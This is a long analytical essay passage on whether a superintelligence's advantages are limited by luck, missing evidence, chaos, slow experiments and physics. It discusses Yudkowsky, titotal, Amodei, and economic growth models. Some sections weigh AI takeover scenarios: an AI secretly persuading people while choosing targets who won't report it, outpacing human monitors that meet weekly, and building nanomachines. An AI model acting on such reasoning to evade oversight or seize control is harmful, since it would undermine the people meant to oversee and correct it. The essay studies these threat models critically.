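The more luck affects the outcome, the less often the better strategist wins. Suppose two strategists compete, the better one's plan is worth one unit more on average, and luck changes the value of each plan by an amount that follows a bell curve. If that amount has a standard deviation of half a unit, the better strategist wins 92% of the time. If it has a standard deviation of five units, the better strategist wins only 56% of the time.

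Repetition can restore much of the advantage. If the two strategists compete a hundred times and luck is independent each time, the better one has about an 85% chance of winning more than half the contests. Casinos make money from small edges in this way. A long-term strategy can also consist of many short steps, with a new decision after each result. When Leela starts without a rook, it avoids exchanges, waits for errors and changes its plan when they come, so it doesn't need to foresee the position fifty moves ahead. The argument is strongest for elaborate plans that have to succeed at the first attempt and for conflicts that one early mistake can end.

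Barak and Edelman also use data on Swedish men who took the army's entrance examinations. The chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and doctors about 1.2. The executives nevertheless earned three times as much as the doctors. If the ability to process information were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%. This evidence has the same weakness as other studies of careers, since it covers only the human range and boards choose executives for many reasons. Executives of larger firms also tended to have higher scores. That doesn't prove that ability made those firms successful, but it fits poorly with the idea that ability stops mattering at the top.

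Another of their arguments concerns training. An AI that learns from rewards may have to take many steps before it finds out whether it has succeeded. If each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end, the chance of getting through H steps is

$$(1 - p)^H$$

With a 1% chance of failing at each step, an AI would get through 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. A company can't go back and retry a failed merger the way a chess program can return to an earlier position.

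One reader of the essay objected that an AI needs to find only one long-term strategy with a large advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such strategy. A proof would require that, but they claimed only that the evidence doesn't support loss of control, and even if such a strategy exists, an AI would have to find it to use it. Another reader thought they had the professions the wrong way round, and that mathematicians can plan further ahead than company leaders. Many company leaders worry mostly about the next quarter, while Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, without knowing whether it would work. Grigori Perelman later turned his outline into a proof.

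The second objection has grown stronger since 2022. The Navier–Stokes proof and the translation of a 500,000-line program both took AI systems very many steps. If AI systems had a 1% chance of an irreversible mistake per step, they could hardly ever finish such work, so they must either make fewer mistakes or recover from most of them. But someone can check a proof or a program when it is finished, so both tasks are short-term by Barak and Edelman's definition, however long they take. Nobody has yet compared an AI that ran a large organisation for years with a person who ran one with AI tools, and only that kind of evidence would test their central claim.

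Their point about tools is easy to see in chess. The $300 prize wasn't open to anyone suspected of using a computer. That rule made sense because a player with an extra queen and a program as strong as Leela would almost certainly beat Leela. The two sides would be about equally able, and the player would have far more material. If people have AI tools nearly as capable as a hostile AI, their larger resources should also count heavily.

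That requires the tools to be reliable and people to be able to judge their advice. Barak and Edelman expect checking an AI's reasoning to be easier than producing it, which is often true in mathematics. By their own definition, though, nobody can properly judge a long-term strategy in advance. They also note that teams of a person and a program used to beat programs playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. If the same happened in strategy, people could keep up only by letting their own AI choose the plan, which would mean relying on the kind of long-term system that Barak and Edelman hoped to avoid.

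## What can be inferred and predicted from limited evidence

Both players in a chess game can see the whole board. Outside chess, much of what matters is hidden or hasn't happened yet, and thinking harder doesn't reveal it. The size of an AI's advantage therefore depends partly on how much any mind could learn from the available evidence and how far ahead it could predict.

### Three frames of a falling apple

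Yudkowsky made the boldest claim about inference from limited evidence in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 on our scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change in brightness, one each second and always by a factor of exactly 256. The changes stop after about a month and a half, having conveyed 4.2 million bits. Scientists work out that the bits form a grid, and after years of study they have two rival theories of what it means. A second grid arrives ten years later and favours the theory that the grids are pictures of objects in a five-dimensional space. A third arrives ten years after that. From these pictures the scientists infer how the objects move, and the fifth picture looks almost exactly as they expect.

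The alien senders turn out to be slow and not very bright, and they seem to be running our universe as a simulation on their computer. People study the aliens' psychology, persuade them to give us internet access, and send their laboratories orders that result in tiny machines under human control. This takes half a billion years for the people but three days for the aliens, who suspect nothing. In the story, the people represent an AI and the aliens represent us.

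Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using what he saw efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a webcam video of a falling apple would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "under direct consideration" by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. It might even guess general relativity from the first frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

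He reasons that the laws of physics are short and that evidence narrows the possibilities very fast. Each yes-or-no observation can rule out up to half of the remaining possibilities, so twenty can pick out one in a million. One reader guessed that general relativity would fit into less than a kilobyte of computer code, or about 8,000 bits. A single webcam image contains millions of bits, so by that estimate one frame would be more than enough to pick out the theory.

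Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what can be inferred from a given amount of evidence. A repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version, and a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. But he objects to assuming that this limit must be close to what people can infer. He compares it to the power of a supernova, which is also limited but far more than a flame-retardant suit could withstand.

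### The ideal reasoner

Yudkowsky's standard of efficiency is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. Imagine a reasoner that considers every computer program that could have produced its observations. Each program has a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. The total weight behind a set of observations x is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p)\, =\, x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

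where the sum covers every program p whose output on the computer U begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. As new observations arrive, the reasoner discards the programs that got them wrong and uses the rest to predict what comes next. Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence favours simple environments in the same way.

Suppose the reasoner predicts each new bit by choosing the answer with more weight. Whenever it is wrong, it discards at least half of the remaining weight. If the program that really produces the data is 1,000 bits long, that program starts with a weight of 2<sup>−1000</sup> and never loses it. The weights add up to at most 1, so the reasoner can be wrong at most 1,000 times, however long the data go on. Genewein and colleagues note that no other method makes fewer mistakes when averaged over all computable worlds.

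Nobody can build this reasoner, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will ever produce the right output. Brute-force approximations need rapidly growing computing power for steady gains. Genewein and colleagues say that training a large model to predict internet text can be viewed as a limited approximation of this ideal, though they don't know how far the approach can go. Yudkowsky himself would bet, at moderate odds, that no superintelligence will come close to using its evidence efficiently.

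The claim about the apple is also less impressive than it sounds, because Solomonoff induction gives every computable theory, including general relativity, some weight before the first frame arrives. The important quantity is its weight after the frames. If two programs both reproduce everything the camera has recorded and one is 20 bits longer, the longer program has about a millionth of the other's weight. It will not catch up unless the camera records something the shorter program did not predict.

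### What the frames leave out

titotal, the blogger who played Stockfish with an extra queen, is a computational physicist, and he replied to Yudkowsky in 2023. He grants that a superintelligence might write down Einstein's equations while playing with mathematics. His question is whether the frames would give it any reason to believe them, since otherwise it couldn't put them to use.

He also grants that the first few frames would teach it a great deal. One image rules out an enormous number of possible worlds. If the apple has turned slightly by the second frame, points near the middle of the red patch have moved further than points near its edge. Some markings have disappeared on one side, and new ones have appeared on the other. An AI could infer from this that the patch is a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame lets it estimate the apple's acceleration:

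$$a \approx \frac{x_3 - 2x_2 + x_1}{(\Delta t)^2}$$

The x terms are how far the apple has fallen by each frame, and Δt is the time between frames. At thirty frames a second, the numerator is about a centimetre, so the apple is speeding up. The AI can't yet tell whether the acceleration is constant, because any three positions fit some constant acceleration, so it needs a fourth frame to check. By the twentieth frame it is almost certain, and the twenty-first adds very little. titotal compares this to photographing a dark room with the lens cap on, where a 400-megapixel camera captures hardly more than a Game Boy camera does.

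The AI still has no evidence for Newton's theory, which holds that masses attract each other. If two apples fall side by side, they don't visibly move together. With apples of 0.1 kg half a metre apart, each gives the other an acceleration of

$$\frac{Gm}{r^2} = \frac{6.67 \times 10^{-11} \times 0.1}{0.5^2} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-11}\ \text{m/s}^2$$

In ten seconds this attraction would move each apple just over a billionth of a metre. titotal gives about a tenth of that, apparently by mistake, but either movement is too small for the AI to detect. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the apples move about a millionth of a pixel, and a gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder than they pull on each other. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls in the eighteenth century, he used a 160-kilogram ball, a specially built balance and an enclosure to keep out the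 wind.

Several theories simpler than Newton's fit the frames. The camera might be on a spaceship that is accelerating steadily, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Objects might even speed up naturally unless something stops them. To explain the frames with Newton's theory, the AI has to suppose that there is an off-screen object about 10<sup>25</sup> times as massive as anything in view, with its centre millions of times further away. It also has no evidence that the pull weakens with the square of the distance, because the apple doesn't fall far enough for any change to show.

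General relativity is even harder to infer. Near the Earth's surface, it differs from Newton's theory by around one part in a billion. Astronomers could tell the two theories apart because Mercury's orbit turns about a hundredth of a degree more per century than Newton's theory predicts. They also photographed stars during a solar eclipse and found that the Sun's gravity bends starlight by about a two-thousandth of a degree, as Einstein had predicted. An AI that has seen only an apple has no reason to prefer Einstein's theory to simpler ones that explain everything it has seen.

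titotal ends with a trick. He had illustrated his post with a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, and both came from computer animations whose code used neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. An AI that confidently deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

### The best answers to titotal

Some readers replied that Newton's theory seems simpler only because people learn it first. Solomonoff induction weights a theory by how briefly it can be stated, even if its predictions take a lot of computing. Einstein's equations are short for someone who already knows the geometry of curved spaces. titotal answered that curved spacetime seemed natural to Einstein because he already had special relativity and the laws of electromagnetism, which the AI wouldn't have. Even if Einstein's theory were as simple as Newton's, it would have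 to compete with the much simpler idea that everything accelerates downwards at a constant rate.

Other readers thought the AI could learn more from the light than from the apple's fall. Shadows, coloured fringes and drops of water on the apple all contain clues to how light behaves, and an AI might use them to work out electromagnetism and then relativity. However, a webcam records only three broad bands of colour, and noise would probably hide the finer details.

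A program also has to produce the actual pixels, so it must describe the camera, the apple and the planet as well as the laws of physics. One reader thought these objects would take far more bits to describe than the laws, and another guessed that a megabyte or so might cover them. Nobody in the discussion calculated the number, but the original count of 8,000 bits was clearly too low.

titotal has the better of the argument about three frames. Yudkowsky's broader point, that careful analysis gets far more out of data than a glance does, is easier to defend. In 2022 one reader of the story posted a file of numbers from an obscure program and asked others to decode it as if it were an alien message. He allowed two weeks, and they found the complete rule in two days. They had some help, because the numbers were in a standard format and the file recorded everything the program had done.

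A real AI would also start with human records, and could look up general relativity in an encyclopedia. titotal agrees that no real AGI would be nearly as constrained as the one in his example. Human records probably support many conclusions that nobody has drawn yet. Astronomers have found planets they can't see. They did this by measuring slight, regular dips in the light of distant stars and applying what earlier scientists had learned about light and orbits. A much better reasoner might make many more discoveries from existing archives.

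But titotal's argument still applies wherever the records fit two theories equally well, as happens in Yudkowsky's own story. For ten years, the scientists in a world full of Einsteins can't decide whether the stars' message shows a five-dimensional space or the workings of a simple grid-based program. Then two more minutes of data, the first 128 bits of the second picture, rule out every leading version of the program theory.

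### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Even a mind that knew all the laws of physics couldn't necessarily predict the future. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and said that for such an intelligence nothing would be uncertain. Heninger and Johnson answer him with chaos theory. A system is chaotic if small errors in what one knows about it grow exponentially:

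$$d(t) = d_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

Here d<sub>0</sub> is the error in the first measurement, d(t) is the error after time t, and λ is how fast errors grow. If a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches D, it stays useful for a time

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{D}{d_0}$$

Suppose a superintelligence measures the starting state of a chaotic system a million times more precisely than we can. A million is about 2^20, so its forecasts last only as much longer than ours as errors take to double about 20 times. That is about 20 days if errors double every day, or 20 minutes if they double every minute. To gain the same amount again, it would have to make its measurements another million times more precise.

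There is also a limit to how precise measurements can be. Heninger and Johnson point out that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. An atom is about 10<sup>−10</sup> metres wide, and an error of that size has to double about 53 times to reach 1,000 kilometres. If errors in a weather forecast doubled once a day, nobody could predict a storm's position two months ahead to within 1,000 kilometres. The real limit is probably shorter than two months, because small eddies in the air change much faster than large weather systems, so the smallest errors grow fastest.

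Weather forecasts for the next few days have improved steadily as computers have become faster. After about ten days, though, the simulations do worse than a guess based on the usual weather for the time of year. Better measurements and models could extend that limit only slowly.

In many chaotic systems, the averages are predictable even when the details aren't. Anyone can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January. In other systems, the averages also shift unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. Errors also grow at very different rates in different systems. The solar system is chaotic, but errors take millions of years to become large, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. Knowing that a system is chaotic is therefore little help in judging how far ahead it can be predicted unless one also knows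 λ, the rate at which errors grow.

### Predicting a person

Human behaviour might be chaotic as well. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave either chaotically or in more orderly ways. Nobody knows whether microscopic uncertainty in a brain regularly grows until it changes what the person does. Heninger and Johnson think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably inherently unpredictable. If so, even a superintelligence couldn't always foresee how someone would respond, which would make it harder to gain "precise, long-term control" over them.

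That is a good argument against any story in which an AI scripts a long conversation in advance and the person replies exactly as expected. If tiny uncertainties about someone's state of mind doubled every minute, knowing that state a million times more precisely would extend the script by only 20 minutes.

Influencing people usually takes much less precision than that. A shopkeeper can predict that a sale will bring in more customers without knowing anything about neurons. Many disturbances in people's lives also die out instead of growing. A commuter who drops her keys and misses a train will probably still be at her desk by ten o'clock.

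An AI could also succeed by approaching many people, even if it couldn't predict any of them well. If each person has a 1% chance of agreeing to a strange request, an AI that asks 500 people has a better than 99% chance that at least one will agree. But anyone who refused could report the request, so an AI that had to avoid attention would need to choose its targets much more carefully. People's unpredictability would therefore be a greater obstacle to a secret plan than to an advertising campaign.

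### Physics, computation and logic

Genewein and colleagues list several other limits that would apply to any superintelligence. One is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, known as Landauer's principle:

$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

where k<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, and at the Landauer limit that would be enough to erase about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits every second. The limit is real, but it leaves an enormous amount of room.

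The speed of light may become a limit sooner. A signal needs at least 67 milliseconds to reach the other side of the Earth, and a chip running at three billion cycles a second completes 200 million cycles in that time. An AI spread across the planet would have to work like a company with distant branch offices, because its parts couldn't communicate at every step. The list also includes the need to wait for events in real time, since some processes can't be simulated well enough to avoid it, which limits how quickly an AI can run experiments.

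Some limits come from computational complexity, which is how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. A delivery driver who wants the shortest route through 20 towns and back has about 60 quadrillion routes to choose from. Most computer scientists think that no method can solve every large problem of this kind exactly in a reasonable time. But Genewein and colleagues point out that such results often describe the worst case, and that approximate solutions often work well. When distances behave as they do on a map, a fast method is guaranteed to find a route no more than 50% longer than the shortest one, and in practice the driver can usually do much better.

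The number of possible chess games is a misleading guide to how hard it is to play well. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, estimates that with about 30 options at each turn and 60 turns in a game, there are about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences of moves, more than there are particles in the universe. No computer will ever examine them all. Yet Stockfish beats every human player, because it only has to find better moves than its opponent.

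The same is often true in science. To describe the 28 electrons in one repeating unit of a salt crystal exactly, a physicist would have to track 10<sup>84</sup> combinations of positions, even if each electron had only 1,000 possible positions. Physicists instead use approximations, which help them find promising materials but have large errors for some properties. Nobody knows how far a better mind could reduce those errors.

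Experts could also be wrong about how hard some problems are. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that the work needed to solve one well-known class of logic puzzles grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. These refutations have not been confirmed, but if one held up, some problems would be easier than most experts believed, though they might still be too hard to solve in practice.

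Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, describes a related limit that he calls computational irreducibility. In *Can AI Solve Science?* he argues that there is no shortcut for predicting some systems, so a person or an AI would have to do about as much computation as the system itself does. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* he adds that every such system also has "pockets" of simpler behaviour, which brains use to get by without simulating every detail. A better mind might find many more of these pockets, and we can't infer from his principle how useful they would be.

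Logic also limits what can be predicted. Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. An AI couldn't get round this, but it rarely needs an answer for every possible program. People trying to control an AI face a similar limit, because no general test can determine, for every program, whether it will do something harmful. They can still prove things about particular programs, especially those designed to be easy to check.

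None of these limits settles whether a particular ability is possible. Genewein and colleagues say that their list doesn't make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. To predict that, one has to know how much precision the task requires and what approximations are available.

### Heylighen: problems without clear boundaries

Heylighen argues that inference and prediction soon reach their limits in practice. He accepts that more computing greatly improves performance at well-defined problems such as chess, programming and proving theorems. But most human decisions concern people, markets, societies and ecosystems, whose future is uncertain because of chance events, missing information and unforeseen developments. He says that extra reasoning brings diminishing returns in these cases because reliable information is limited. For example,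 crime statistics may show roughly where and when crime is likely, but no system can use them to predict who will commit which crime and when.

His argument is easiest to assess if one divides a forecaster's typical error into two parts:

$$\text{total error}^2 = \text{unavoidable error}^2 + \text{reasoning error}^2$$

Suppose an expert's predictions are typically wrong by 10 points. If the unavoidable error is 8 points, the reasoning error is 6, because the squares of independent errors add (64 + 36 = 100). A perfect reasoner with the same evidence would still be wrong by 8 points, an improvement of only 20%. But if the unavoidable error is 2 points, a perfect reasoner could reduce the total by 80%. The expert's record looks the same in both cases, so we can't tell from human errors alone how close people are to the best possible accuracy.

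Heylighen cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think that many practical tasks are more like the first case and that even very capable AI may not do much better than human experts at them. That could be true of many political forecasts. But early weather forecasters could have said the same about their work, and forecasts kept improving for decades. The best sign of being near a limit would be that a series of better methods and more computing power brought almost no improvement, although all the methods might still fail to use the same clue.

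He also mentions early findings by Kirgis and colleagues (2026) that AI agents do significantly worse than people at open-ended research, even with plenty of computing power. This is evidence about the weaknesses of current systems, but not of a low limit on how well AI could do, because people's better results on the same task show that there is room to improve.

Heylighen also argues from the frame problem, the difficulty of deciding which facts are relevant when there are too many to check. He imagines an AI that tries to remove every obstacle to making paperclips. It would have to consider termites, rust, sunspots, nesting birds and much else, work out how to deal with each, and then check how its solutions affected each other. He concludes that it could never finish, however intelligent it was.

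Agents don't have to plan for everything, though Heylighen is right that none could. Builders put up factories without first listing every possible sunspot, and they deal with most problems when they occur. Heylighen explains that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>2000</sup> possible 500-word answers, and that a language model can write a good one because it considers only plausible next words. If AI systems can already ignore most irrelevant possibilities when they write, we can't conclude from the number of possibilities alone that they will plan badly.

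His point about information is stronger. He notes that language models have benefited from thousands of years of human observation and have now absorbed most of what people have written down. To learn much more about the world, an AI would need new data. How quickly it could get that data would depend on instruments and experiments as well as intelligence, and also on people, as long as they decided what the AI could see. An AI in a sealed computer is in roughly the position of titotal's webcam watcher, while one with access to millions of cameras and private messages would have far more evidence than any human expert.

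### Steering without a long forecast

The calculations about chaos so far assume that the forecaster looks once and then waits. An agent that can keep looking and acting can do much better, because it can correct errors while they are small. Suppose errors double every hour. Without correction, a small error grows by a factor of almost 17 million in a day. If the agent checks the situation and corrects it every 15 minutes, the error grows by only 19% between checks. Similarly, a cyclist can ride a mile by correcting each wobble as it comes, without being able to predict the wobbles in advance.

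The agent has to notice the error, be able to correct it, and act before it becomes too large. When those conditions hold, steering requires much less foresight than Heninger and Johnson's limits might suggest. Those limits, like Barak and Edelman's doubts about long-term strategy, matter most for plans that allow no corrections, such as a secret attack.

The people in *That Alien Message* carry out a secret attack, but they have more than 100 million years to think for each alien day. They can study every reaction and plan their next move long before the aliens finish a sentence. Their victory owes at least as much to this speed as to their skill at drawing conclusions from a few bits. A real AI would have a much smaller lead in speed, and it would have to wait as long as everyone else for some of the events it needed to learn from.

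Chaos also hinders people who want to stop an AI. They have to predict what it will do and what will happen if they intervene, and small errors in their understanding of the situation can grow as fast as the AI's. They may need to prepare for many possible attacks, while the AI has to choose only one. They may also miss a small early change that later makes a large difference.

A modest difference in foresight could matter in such a contest. If errors double every day, a side with measurements a thousand times more accurate can predict about ten days further ahead. Neither side knows what will happen next year, but the better-informed side has about ten days to prepare for something the other can't yet predict.

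Defenders can also use feedback, by watching the AI closely and correcting problems early. Much then depends on how quickly each side notices a change and responds. A monitoring program might react within seconds, but if it must refer every alarm to a committee that meets weekly, an AI that acts every few minutes will make a thousand or more moves between meetings.

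## Experiments, construction and other steps that thinking cannot skip

An AI that chooses its next move in seconds may still have to wait months to learn whether the last one worked. Cells take time to divide, concrete takes weeks to harden, and patients have to take a new drug for some time before anyone can tell whether it helps. Faster thinking doesn't speed up steps like these, so they become bottlenecks for the whole process.

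In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how much a computer gains when only part of a job can run faster. The same arithmetic applies to a project in which AI speeds up only the thinking:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here p is the share of the project's time spent thinking, and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes. Suppose a ten-year project is 80% thinking. If the thinking becomes instant, the other two years remain, so the project runs five times faster. If the project is 95% thinking, only six months remain and it runs twenty times faster. Most of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase in thinking speed, which makes the 80% project run 3.6 times faster. A hundredfold increase makes it run only 4.8 times faster. Pure mathematics is almost all thinking, which may be one reason AI did so well at it in 2026.

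Amdahl's law treats the slow steps as fixed, but better thinking can also get rid of some of them. A team that needs ten rounds of experiments, each lasting two months, spends 20 months in the laboratory. If a better designer needs only two rounds, the team spends four. To allow for this, divide the slow part by a factor q:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p)/q + p/s}$$

If the thinking in the first project becomes instant and the slow steps also take a quarter of the time, the project runs twenty times faster instead of five. We can roughly estimate p from a project's current schedule, but not q, which depends on how many of today's experiments a better thinker could do without. People who agree that experiments are slow can still disagree widely about q.

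An AI could also work on many projects at the same time. Ten ovens bake ten times as many loaves as one, although each loaf takes as long as before. This helps when the projects don't depend on each other and someone has paid for the equipment they need.

### Amodei's forecast for biology

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei suggests thinking about intelligence as economists think about labour or land, and estimating task by task how much a bit more of it would help. He calls this gain the "marginal returns to intelligence". It may be small if a project is short of something else, just as an air force that is short of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in these estimates.

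In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He argues that five things would still limit it. First, experiments would take time because animals and machines can only go so fast. Second, it would lack data in some fields. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Third, some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Fourth, laws, habits and governments slow many things down, as they have slowed nuclear power. Fifth, the AI could not break the laws of physics.

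Amodei expects most of these constraints to loosen with time. A clever enough physicist can help build a bigger accelerator, and a clever enough biologist might learn from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals. He therefore rejects the idea that such an AI would transform the world in days, but also the idea that it would add very little.

For biology, he guesses that AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. A small number of people make these discoveries, often several each, which suggests to him that a shortage of ability limits them. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Most of the discoveries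 don't depend on each other, so an AI could pursue many at once. He is very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in a single year, because experiments need several rounds and each takes time.

By Amdahl's law, the tenfold speed-up Amodei forecasts is possible only if the slow steps shrink to a tenth or less of the time the whole process takes now, even if the thinking takes no time at all. Experiments and trials surely take up more than a tenth of biology's time, so the forecast can hold only if AI eliminates many of them or runs them in parallel. CRISPR is good evidence that some delays last only because nobody has had the right idea, but Amodei picked it with hindsight. Biologists in the 1980s knew many other odd facts about bacteria, and someone looking for the useful one might have had to test a lot of them. People who make several great discoveries may have better laboratories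 and more money than their rivals, as well as more talent.

His account of clinical trials is more convincing. He says they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so it takes a huge trial to see any effect. The number of patients a trial needs goes roughly as

$$n \propto \frac{1}{d^2}$$

where d is the size of the drug's effect compared with the ordinary differences between patients. A drug whose effect is five times as large needs about a twenty-fifth as many patients. If an AI designed much better drugs, trials would become shorter without anyone changing the rules.

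Moderna settled on the design of its COVID vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines after about nine months, though Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved only a few days, because manufacturing and testing took nearly all of the nine months. Yet the testing was quick by the standards of medicine, partly because the vaccines worked so well. Treatments for ageing would be much harder to test quickly, since their effects take decades to appear. Amodei says researchers would first need a reliable early sign of ageing to measure.

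One reader in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that Amodei assumes AI will become slightly smarter than the best people and then stay at that level for 5 to 10 years, without saying why. In a footnote, Amodei says that AI will probably help build better AI, but that the same diminishing returns will make this matter less than one might think. His forecast therefore depends on bottlenecks in AI research as well as in biology.

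### Economies and their weakest links

Economists make a similar argument about whole economies. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that each of us has 100 million times as many transistors on the desk as people had in the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times more productive. A computer can do a calculation almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which calculation is worth doing. The Conversable Economist blog post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes this as a strong reason to expect little extra growth in the near term, even if AI keeps improving very fast.

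Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, have put numbers on the idea. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, ask what would happen to output if machines could do some tasks without limit while everything else stayed the same:

$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-c}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Y is output, and c is the share of GDP that now goes to the automated tasks. The exponent depends on σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 1/2, the exponent is 1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law with instant thinking. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which means tasks substitute less easily for each other and the gains are smaller.

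Software accounts for about 2% of GDP. If machines produced unlimited software, total output would rise by 2% with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1/2, and by under 1% with σ at 0.3. If machines instead did half of all paid work, which is about a third of GDP, and could do it in unlimited quantities, output would rise by just under a fifth with σ at 0.3 and more than triple with σ at 3/4. The result depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for an economy full of capable AI.

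These calculations also assume that the replaced workers stay idle. If machines replaced half the workforce, many of those people could move into nursing, building and other work that machines still couldn't do. Output would then rise by more than the formula gives.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that machines have improved at any given task at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have, so most past growth came from handing more tasks to machines. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how quickly tasks had passed to machines, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace was half of ChatGPT's figure, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

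Their preliminary draft of March 2026 projects the same process forward. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth is close to 10% by 2040, and incomes in the model become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. The model thus allows both slow and explosive growth, although both cases have weak links.

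In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey thinks economists and AI optimists disagree mainly because economists take weak links much more seriously. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor discusses a version of the model whose fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040, but predicts at least 30%, expecting automation to come sooner than Jones will consider. The model can't show who is right, because its users have to supply the pace at which machines improve. It does show that an AI could be brilliant at a large share of all work for years while the economy grew only a little faster.

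### The nanofactory

Molecular nanotechnology is the example that has caused the most argument. In the 1980s and early 1990s the engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines that would build things molecule by molecule, with belts, gears and arms far too small to see. The goal was a factory of such machines. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, it might fit on a desk, run on electricity and turn natural gas or propane into large products made of "diamondoid", a family of very stiff, diamond-like materials, with every atom in its intended place. If one factory could build another, there could soon be many.

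Yudkowsky has long used this idea to illustrate how a superintelligence might stop depending on human industry. In his scenario, the superintelligence designs proteins, has ordinary laboratories make them, and uses them to build better and better tools until it has diamondoid machines. He offers this as a lower bound, since a superintelligence would probably find something better. The scenario is a severe test of how much thinking can replace experiment, because a person would expect to need decades of trial and error for the same work.

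titotal (2023), in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, went through what researchers had actually achieved. The collaboration began in the early 2000s under two theorists, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, and hoped to have nanofactories in commercial use by 2030. Its first task was to pick up two carbon atoms with a tool, put them on a diamond surface and take the tool away.

Building at the atomic scale is harder than laying bricks because the tool has to form a chemical bond with its load and break the bond at the right moment. titotal compares it to gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then tearing your hand off. In simulations of one early design, the carbon being placed came away with the tool in four runs out of five. A later paper reported that the same tool worked every time, which titotal finds hard to believe. The calculations also showed that two tools would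 stick together if they met.

Only one experimental team joined the project, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, and it gave up on diamond after ten months. Apparently only one group had ever imaged the atoms on the relevant diamond surface, so the team would have had no good way to tell whether it had succeeded. It switched to silicon and made a tiny switch that a tool could flip. Nobody in the project ever placed a few carbon atoms on diamond. titotal guesses that at the current rate nanofactories are at least 60 years away, if they are possible at all.

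It isn't obvious how much a far better thinker would have changed. It might have foreseen the imaging problem, started with silicon and spared the theorists years of work on diamond. But it would still have needed a better instrument to see the diamond surface, and someone would have had to build and test that instrument. The project also had less money than its members wanted and almost no experimenters, so its slow progress was partly due to a lack of effort.

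A reader objected that titotal had studied what people could do in the near future, while Yudkowsky's claim is about a superintelligence. titotal's forecast does cover only the next decade or so, and it assumes no intelligence explosion. In reply, titotal asked what could count as evidence against the scenario if the physical difficulties didn't. He is right that the difficulties are evidence, but they are weaker evidence if a superintelligence might find ways around them.

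Other readers argued about whether the failure of one scenario should make anyone less worried, since Yudkowsky had offered it only as an example. It should make people a little less worried. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a superintelligence could use diamondoid machines against us and an independent 50% chance that at least one other route would work. The chance that some route works is then 65%, and it drops to 50% if diamondoid machines turn out to be impossible.

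titotal doesn't claim that all tiny machines are impossible. Bacteria copy themselves and build smaller machines inside themselves, and one team used a robot made of folded DNA to attack tumours in mice. Physics clearly allows machines of this size to reproduce. The doubt is about whether anyone could get from there to diamond, and how many experiments it would take.

### The shapes of proteins

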